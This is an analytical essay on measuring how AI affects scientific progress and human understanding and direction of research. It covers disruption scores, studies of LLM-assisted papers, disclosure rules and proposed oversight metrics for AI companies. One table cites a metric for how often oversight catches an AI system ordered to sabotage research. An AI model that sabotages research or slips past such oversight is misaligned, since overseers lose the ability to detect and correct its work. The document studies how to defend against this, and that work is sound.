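Several of these trends are older than language models. Johan Chu and James Evans, also a co-author of Hao's, published *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. They studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers and found that the most-cited papers are harder to displace in larger fields. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received about 9% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and about 17% when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many papers rely on the well-known ones.

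If they are right, AI could slow the turnover of ideas just by helping people write more papers, even if it didn't favor any topic. Limiting the number of papers would then address the slowdown better than changing the AI.

Another long-running trend is the decline in disruptive papers, which make readers stop citing the work that came before. The usual measure is

disruption = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

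where a is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but nothing in its reference list, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the older works. If a = 8, b = 2 and c = 10, the score is 6/20, or 0.3. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that average scores had fallen by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

Other researchers dispute the decline. Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a paper with no references in the database automatically gets the highest score, and that such papers are much more common in older records. Park and his co-authors reply that the decline remains when they allow for this.

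Longer reference lists also lower the score. Suppose the paper in the example had cited additional older works, and 3 of the 8 papers counted in a also cited one of them. Then a and b would both be 5, and the score would drop to 0, although the paper's ideas would be the same. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the average number of references grew in all five disciplines they studied. If AI makes it easier to find and add references, disruption scores will fall for that reason alone. Hao and colleagues found lower scores for AI papers, but they would need to compare papers with equally long reference lists to show that the AI papers' ideas are less original.

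We can't attribute any of these changes to AI without knowing what would have happened without it. Bekkerman and colleagues tried to find out by fitting a line to each trend and testing whether it bends in 2022. Apart from the use of certain words, most trends continued much as before. Topic diversity in computer science had been falling almost steadily since 2015, and if anything the decline has slowed slightly since 2021. This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval. But the data include only three years after 2022, and scientists adopted AI tools gradually, so the method could easily miss a small effect.

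### More papers, and polish that means less

The best evidence on language models and scientific output comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues. They studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and used the differences in wording to flag later abstracts that a language model had probably helped write. They then tracked authors before and after their first flagged abstract and compared them with similar authors who had none.

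After authors started using AI, they posted 36% more papers to an archive used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. The increase was 53% in biology and 60% in the social sciences. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases, up to 89% in biology. This suggests that AI makes it easier to write in a second language, so more people may get a say in what scientists study.

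The timing of an author's first flagged abstract could exaggerate these gains. If she writes two papers one year and ten the next, that abstract will probably come in the second year, whether or not AI helped her write more. The researchers acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the increase.

They also found that good writing has become a worse guide to good research. They scored each abstract for complexity, based on the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference.

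Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak work. Reviewers may also have recognised the AI's style and marked the papers down for it, which would produce the same pattern. Either way, editors can no longer treat fluent writing as a quick sign that authors know their subject. The researchers worry that editors will rely on famous names and universities instead, which would hurt the newcomers whom AI has just helped. That would change who directs science without changing the number of topics studied.

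### Criticism in citations

Scientists also exercise judgment when they cite a paper to disagree with it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested whether AI does the same. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology and hid each sentence containing a citation. Six AI models then wrote replacements based on the paper's title, the section heading and the surrounding sentences. Another model judged whether each citation supported the cited work, contrasted with it or just mentioned it.

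The human authors wrote contrasting citations 19% of the time, and the models 11% to 17% of the time. Depending on the model, the models turned 12.5% to 31% of the human authors' contrasting sentences into supporting ones, but did the reverse only 4% to 8% of the time. Giving one model access to web search made almost no difference.

The difference probably reflects a real habit of these models, but the test was harder for them than for the authors. Someone who has spent a year on a project knows which rival method she is trying to beat, while a model that sees only two sentences may not be able to tell. Researchers should ask other specialists to fill in the same gaps with the same information. If they also write fewer critical citations than the original authors, the missing context explains at least part of the result. The experiment also covers only one subject and models that are now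 old. It tests unedited AI text, and nobody knows how many authors would leave a mistaken endorsement in when editing.

In the experiment, the models tended to cite older and more famous work, but scientists who use AI show the opposite pattern. Kusumegi and colleagues found that after scientists started using AI, they cited work that was about four months younger and 2% less cited than before, relative to non-users. They were also 12% more likely to cite books. Scientists may be using AI to search more widely and then choosing what to cite themselves. If so, they are still directing this part of the work, and testing a model alone is a poor way to learn how people use it.

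Liu and colleagues found one clear advantage for the models. Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7% to 10% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the models. A scientist who used AI to find work outside her own circle might end up with a fairer reference list, as long as she added back the criticism that the models left out.

### What scientists say about their own work

Surveys can cover things that published papers don't record, such as the ideas that scientists never get round to testing. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. More of the researchers said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown than said it had shrunk, and on average they said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Codreanu and colleagues, who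 ran the survey, report that nearly half of respondents used AI every day, and that respondents spent most of the saved time on more research and wanted more help with checking AI output.

People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but there's no reason to think people have become better at estimating. Scientists who like AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it. Asking some scientists to keep diaries, with AI available only in randomly chosen weeks, would give a much better estimate of the time saved.

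The growing backlog is easier to believe because it fits what else we know. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI is helping less with laboratory work than with other research. Tomašev and colleagues argue that as ideas become almost free to produce, the cost of physical experiments will limit what scientists can find out, and subjects where a computer can check results will advance faster than the rest. That could draw scientists towards those subjects, as abundant data could.

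But scientists have always had more ideas than time, and this survey relied on their memory of a change rather than on counts of ideas at two dates. With 637 respondents, random error alone could shift the share reporting a growing backlog, 41%, by about four points either way. A backlog also doesn't show who is directing the research. A laboratory with 200 untested hypotheses may be choosing among them more carefully than it did when it had 20, or it may be testing whichever ones the AI ranks highest.

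Liao and colleagues have shown who proposes ideas in conversations with ChatGPT, but neither their data nor publication records show why a scientist settled on a topic. Researchers could ask scientists directly in a survey. They could draw 300 recent papers at random from topics that are becoming crowded and 300 from topics that aren't, then ask each paper's authors where the question came from, what they gave up to pursue it, and whether they would have chosen it without AI. The crowding would look like a decision if authors in the crowded topics mostly said that the problem was urgent, and more like drift if they mostly said that the data were available and the tool worked. People tend to give neater reasons afterwards than they had at the time, so the researchers should check some of the answers against grant applications and emails from before the work began.

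## How could the indicators be combined, and how would they go wrong?

Old emails and grant applications can show where a research question came from only if somebody kept them. To track how well humans understand and direct research from year to year, a field would need to combine test results with records that researchers make as they work. Several groups have proposed such records, though most were concerned with honesty in research rather than measurement.

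### Labels for results that nobody can explain

Heidari and Mohseni want every paper that reports an AI-found result to state whether any human can explain why the result holds. If a later argument relies on a result nobody can explain, its authors should say so.

The rule about later arguments may be the more useful one. Suppose Lean verifies an AI system's proof of theorem A, which nobody can explain, and a mathematician then uses A to prove theorem B in two pages that any specialist can follow. B looks understood, but a full explanation of why it is true would have to include A. If mathematicians declare which results B and every later theorem use, a program can trace those links and count how many of the field's theorems depend on A.

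The program also has to identify which citations matter, since authors cite many papers only as background. An ordinary reference list doesn't show which works an author has studied. Heidari and Mohseni propose that authors list core references, which they have read and understood, separately from skimmed references, which they have only consulted, perhaps with AI's help. Heidari's own reading shows why this would help. She started with 18 papers, and Claude added about 120 more, each with a short AI-written summary that she used to help decide what to read.

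Nobody can check whether an author read a paper, but a reviewer can ask her to explain it. Her answers can show that she doesn't understand a result she claims to understand, but they will rarely show that she misreported how the authors worked. This is a good reason to prefer labels about what authors understand to rules that only require them to report which tools they used.

### Disclosure rules

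Most existing rules cover tools and tasks. Many publishers record who did what using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a standard list of contributions such as choosing the method or writing the draft. Heidari and Mohseni want authors to add what AI did and what people did in each phase, in a form that software can read. The Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT), by Yana Suchikova and colleagues, similarly classifies the tasks that researchers hand to AI. Heidari and Mohseni point out that such schemes record where researchers used AI but not where they should have used it.

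The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) reached a third edition in May 2026, and Heidari and Mohseni cite a fourth. The Commission's *Updated guidance on generative AI in research* lists their principles as accountability, transparency and responsibility. According to Humboldt University of Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines*, researchers should now verify cited sources, factual claims and summaries, and be open about their use of AI when working with third parties. This advice is sound, but a researcher could follow it for every sentence of an AI-written paper and still be unable to explain why its main result is true.

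Mathematicians have come closer to asking for understanding. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which has more than 2,600 signatories and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, asks authors to include a section on the tools they used and holds them alone responsible for correctness. It also suggests that professional organisations might require human descriptions of the central arguments in results obtained by automated tools. Journals should also ask which author will answer questions about each description.

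Disclosure also depends on honesty, and most doctoral students whose abstracts a detector flagged as AI-written seem not to have disclosed any AI use. A field that disclosed everything would therefore seem to depend on AI more than a field that disclosed little. Disclosures are useful for choosing which papers to examine, but ranking fields by them would be a mistake.

### What AI companies measure about themselves

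The most detailed proposals for measuring automation concern AI companies, which are using AI to develop better AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, many of them based on the idea that

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Oversight here means both understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing code. The gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved is a better measure than the number of human checks. If AI systems become more reliable, people can check less without widening the gap. The gap can also widen while people check as much as before, because the systems produce more work or the decisions matter more. Chan and colleagues give neither quantity a unit, so the gap can't be calculated, but their formula is a good guide to what to record.

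Several of the metrics would work in other sciences with small changes.

| Metric for an AI company | Version for a scientific field |
|---|---|
| Defects in AI-generated work, by how closely people reviewed it | Errors in published results, by how closely referees read them |
| A survey on what AI contributed to each high-stakes decision | The same survey whenever a laboratory or funder picks a project |
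| How often oversight catches an AI system with orders to sabotage research | How often scientists catch planted errors |
| A list of what AI agents may do without approval | The same list for each laboratory |

Defect rates can understate the value of close review if people save it for the riskiest analyses. Suppose people review 100 AI-written analyses closely and glance at 100 others, and 8 in each group later turn out to be wrong. Close review may still have helped, because the analyses chosen for it may have contained more errors to begin with. A laboratory could find out by choosing at random which analyses get a close review.

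Other metrics work poorly outside AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking computing costs as a share of all research spending, since the share should rise as AI takes over work from people. In other sciences, equipment spending is a much weaker sign of AI's role because it can be high for unrelated reasons. Particle physicists, for example, were building enormous machines decades ago.

According to OpenAI's published figures on its own research, as reported by the technology site Gear Live (2026), its AI agents did about 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours a person worked. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI warns that such data can be "hard to interpret". An intervention might mean that a researcher spotted a flaw in the method, or that she told the agent to try again after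 a program crashed.

OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern". According to Fortune (2026), the company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks "under human direction". By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher that could set its own questions. If it succeeds, the share of OpenAI's research questions that come from people will probably fall, so the company should start recording that share now.

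Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that none of the metrics OpenAI and Anthropic publish measures whether their staff understand the work. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns, and question the people responsible for about ninety minutes. Those people can use AI to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. For each important aspect of the research, at least one of them must be able to explain it. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the research until they have fixed the problem. Nobody has tried these audits yet.

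### A scorecard for an imaginary field

A field could combine a test like this with measures of capability and direction. For example, it might verify 400 results in a year. Organisers would draw 40 at random and, for each one, find two specialists who had no part in it. The specialists would study the result, then sit a comprehension test without AI, and the result would count as understood if at least one of them passed. If 14 of the 40 results (35%) were understood, the 95% interval would be about 22% to 51%, so specialists could probably explain between about 90 and 200 of the year's results.

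The organisers have to test the same number of specialists per result every year, because testing more would raise the score even if the field's understanding hadn't improved. If each specialist had a 20% chance of passing on any given result, independently of the others, at least one would pass on 36% of results with two specialists per result, and on 49% with three.

The organisers also ask teams to redo the work for the same 40 results without AI, and they trace each research question back to whoever first proposed it. Two years later, they repeat everything with 40 new results.

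| Indicator | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Results that a specialist can explain | 14 of 40 (35%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Results that a team can reconstruct | 24 of 40 (60%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Questions that came from a person | 28 of 40 (70%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Average | 55% | 55% |

An average of the indicators could stay the same even if a field lost more than half of its ability to work without AI. This could easily happen if AI became a very good tutor, because specialists would learn to explain more results while getting less practice at producing their own.

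The fall in reconstruction is also the only change in the table that is clearly not just chance. With samples of 40, the true fall is probably between 15 and 55 percentage points. The two increases are small enough that chance could explain either, yet they cancel out the fall in the average.

Designers of combined scores sometimes multiply the numbers and take a root instead of adding them, because this penalises a very low value. That hardly helps here, because the score would fall only from 53% to 49%. Reporting the lowest of the three indicators works better, but the result is 35% in the first year and 25% in the third, which makes a collapse in reconstruction look like a modest decline.

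Lin (2025), in *Cognitio Emergens*, objects to reducing complex intellectual work to one score and proposes describing each human-AI partnership with a profile of six capabilities. Capabilities such as "divergent intelligence" are still too vague to measure, but the argument for a profile is sound. A field should publish all three numbers with their intervals rather than an average.

Testing the same 40 results in all three ways also shows how the indicators overlap. The percentages alone show only that between 0 and 14 of the first year's results passed all three tests. They also show that neither specialist could explain at least 14 of the results that answered a question a person had proposed. Lin uses "epistemic alienation" to mean researchers losing interpretive control over knowledge they formally endorse, and these results would be a good place to look for it.

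### Coached answers and borrowed explanations

Tao gives a reason to worry about Goodhart's law now in particular. The goals of mathematics used to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem usually developed a new technique on the way, which others then taught to students, so the number of solved problems was a fair guide to progress on the other goals. Tao expects AI to advance some of these goals but not others, because generative AI is unusually good at producing what a measure rewards without the quality it is meant to indicate, and because the industry profits from achievements it can quote.

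Bodkin and colleagues worry that people will cram for an audit, so they would give short notice, let auditors depart from their planned questions, and give credit only for what people understood when they approved the work. The last rule makes sense for a company, since someone who learns how a system works after approving it wasn't really overseeing it. A field can relax that rule, because if a specialist can answer new questions about a result after studying it for a week, the field understands that result.

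People in a field may learn only the results in the sample. Suppose the organisers announce their 40 results six months early, and specialists study them hard enough to explain 36. If specialists can still explain only 35% of the other 360, they can explain 162 of the 400 results, or about 41%, but the published score is 90%. The organisers should draw the sample as late as they can while still giving candidates time to read.

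Labels are easier to abuse than exams. An author who has read a fluent AI-written explanation may state that she can explain a result, and sincerely believe it. Journals could question a random sample of authors who make this claim. If a share f of the claims are false and a journal checks n of them,

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to plan their audits. If a quarter of the claims are false, 17 checks give a 99% chance of finding one, but if only 5% are false, it takes 90 checks. Spot checks would quickly expose a journal where false claims were common, but would often miss an occasional one. That is probably good enough for a trivial theorem, but researchers who publish a result that many other results depend on should always have to answer questions.

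### Approval without attention

Direction is harder to protect than comprehension, because a record of approvals can stay the same while the approvals come to mean less. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that people can keep prompting an AI agent and approving its actions while paying little attention to detail. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that overseeing a machine erodes the skills that oversight requires. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their permission lists share the weakness, since a rule requiring human approval doesn't specify how careful the review must be.

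Bodkin and colleagues found a possible example in open-source software. They studied how people reviewed changes to the code of AI projects at 224 organisations between early 2024 and June 2026. For changes with no sign of AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%, so an indicator that counted only these reviews would have shown no decline. But the number of comments reviewers made per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of its earlier level for these changes, and to 36% for changes that did show signs of AI use.

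Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. That may be too harsh, because the typical regular contributor was also submitting almost three times as much code. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, the extra code alone would have caused a fall of about this size. They may be just as diligent but have far more to read, though each line still gets less attention than it used to.

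A scorecard can overstate how many research questions come from people if it counts a question as human because a scientist wrote it in her notebook first. She may have been repeating something an AI system told her the day before. Organisers should therefore publish the share of planted flaws that scientists catch alongside the share of questions credited to people.

### Easy results first, and nothing to compare with

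Researchers could raise their field's score by explaining the easy results and leaving the hard ones. Suppose 10 of the 40 results in each sample are important ones that many other papers rely on.

| Results that a specialist can explain | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Other | 8 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All | 14 of 40 (35%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |

The totals are the same as before, but the improvement now looks like a failure. This can happen without anyone cheating, because young researchers who need publications may reasonably prefer four short explanations to one that takes two years. Heidari and Mohseni instead want researchers to work first on results whose failure would have serious consequences, that many others depend on, or that bear on public decisions. The organisers could measure whether a field follows this order by sampling the important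 results separately. They would need to sample more than 10, because a fall from 6 to 2 could still be due to chance.

The lack of a score from before AI is harder to deal with, and it makes a low score weak evidence of AI's effect. The organisers can't get a score from 2019, but they can run the same test on 40 results from the same year that people produced without AI. If specialists could explain 16 of those (40%), the 35% would look much less alarming, though samples this small would miss a real difference of 10 or 15 points. The comparison would be fairest between results of similar difficulty, and it will become impossible in any field where everyone uses AI.

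Software development is fortunate in having a baseline. Bodkin and colleagues could use early 2024 because the code and reviews were still online and their methods for detecting AI found none in that quarter. Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, so there may be little time left to act once they show a problem.

### What it would cost, and who should run it

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits at one AI company would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time auditors need to learn how the company works. At about 45 hours per audit, examining 40 results would take 1,800 hours, or about one working year for one person. If each of the 80 specialists needed three days to study a result and sit the test, that would add another year, and 40 teams of three working for a day would add about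 half a year. In a field of 500 researchers, the total of two and a half years is roughly 0.5% of everyone's working time for one year. That seems manageable every two or three years, although difficult mathematics could take far longer, and tracing where each question came from would take additional time.

The audits are worth paying for only if auditors mark consistently. Bodkin and colleagues would count their trial as successful on consistency if pairs of auditors agreed on at least 90% of their ratings. That threshold is too easy to meet if nearly all the ratings are passes. Two auditors who each passed a random 95% of topics would agree about 90% of the time by chance. A better test is whether auditors agree on which topics failed.

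Companies hold most of the data on how people use their systems, but outsiders would struggle to verify what the companies report. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company might understate how much it has automated for fear of government intervention, and they want independent groups to check the figures. According to the website Globaia, METR carried out such a check inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff interviews, to estimate how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an earlier Anthropic report, had pointed out that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the company's. Visiting auditors should therefore test whether staff understand their work instead of asking them.

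An auditor who depends on a company for income or continued access has a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest remedy is to make audits compulsory and not let the company choose its auditor. Scientific fields would have conflicts of interest too. Members of a field would want to do well if a low score embarrassed them, but they might not try very hard if it brought grants for explaining results.

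Only specialists in the field can write the questions, but someone else should draw the sample and organise the marking. The Leiden Declaration calls for public laboratories, financially independent of industry, to study automated mathematics, and one of these would be a good choice. The laboratory should publish its methods and most of its old questions.

### Should the pass mark depend on the stakes?

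Chan and colleagues don't say how bad their metrics would have to get before a company should slow down. Bodkin and colleagues do set a limit for their audits, which a team fails if it has one critical gap in its knowledge. A single limit for a whole science would be too strict for harmless results or too lax for dangerous ones. Something like the following would be more sensible.

| Kind of result | Minimum requirement |
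|---|---|
| A theorem that nothing else uses | An honest label |
| A result that many papers rely on | A named person who can explain and defend it |
| A result behind a medical treatment or a bridge design | Two such people at different institutions, and a team that can redo the main analysis without AI |

Random sampling doesn't work for enforcing the last of these requirements. If 20 of the year's 400 results affect people's safety, a sample of 40 will include only about two of them, so examiners should test all 20.

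A strict rule requiring explanation would also have kept lithium from patients. Bodkin and colleagues have a good answer to the same problem in AI. Their auditors would expect staff to thoroughly understand a system's design, code and development, and to be familiar with its results, but not to explain why a neural network behaves as it does any better than the rest of the industry can. The equivalent for a drug would be to require people who know how the trials worked, which patients they left out and what the first signs of harm look like, whether or not anyone knows the mechanism.

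The weak point is the comparison with the rest of the industry. If everyone's understanding declines together, the standard falls with it and every team keeps passing. Examiners could prevent this by writing down what a competent specialist can explain today and using that as the minimum in later years.

Whatever the pass mark is, a sample of 40 results will sometimes put a field on the wrong side of it. With a pass mark of 50%, a field whose specialists could explain only 40% of its results would still pass about one time in eight. If funders attach serious consequences to the mark, they should repeat the test with a larger sample whenever the score is close to it.
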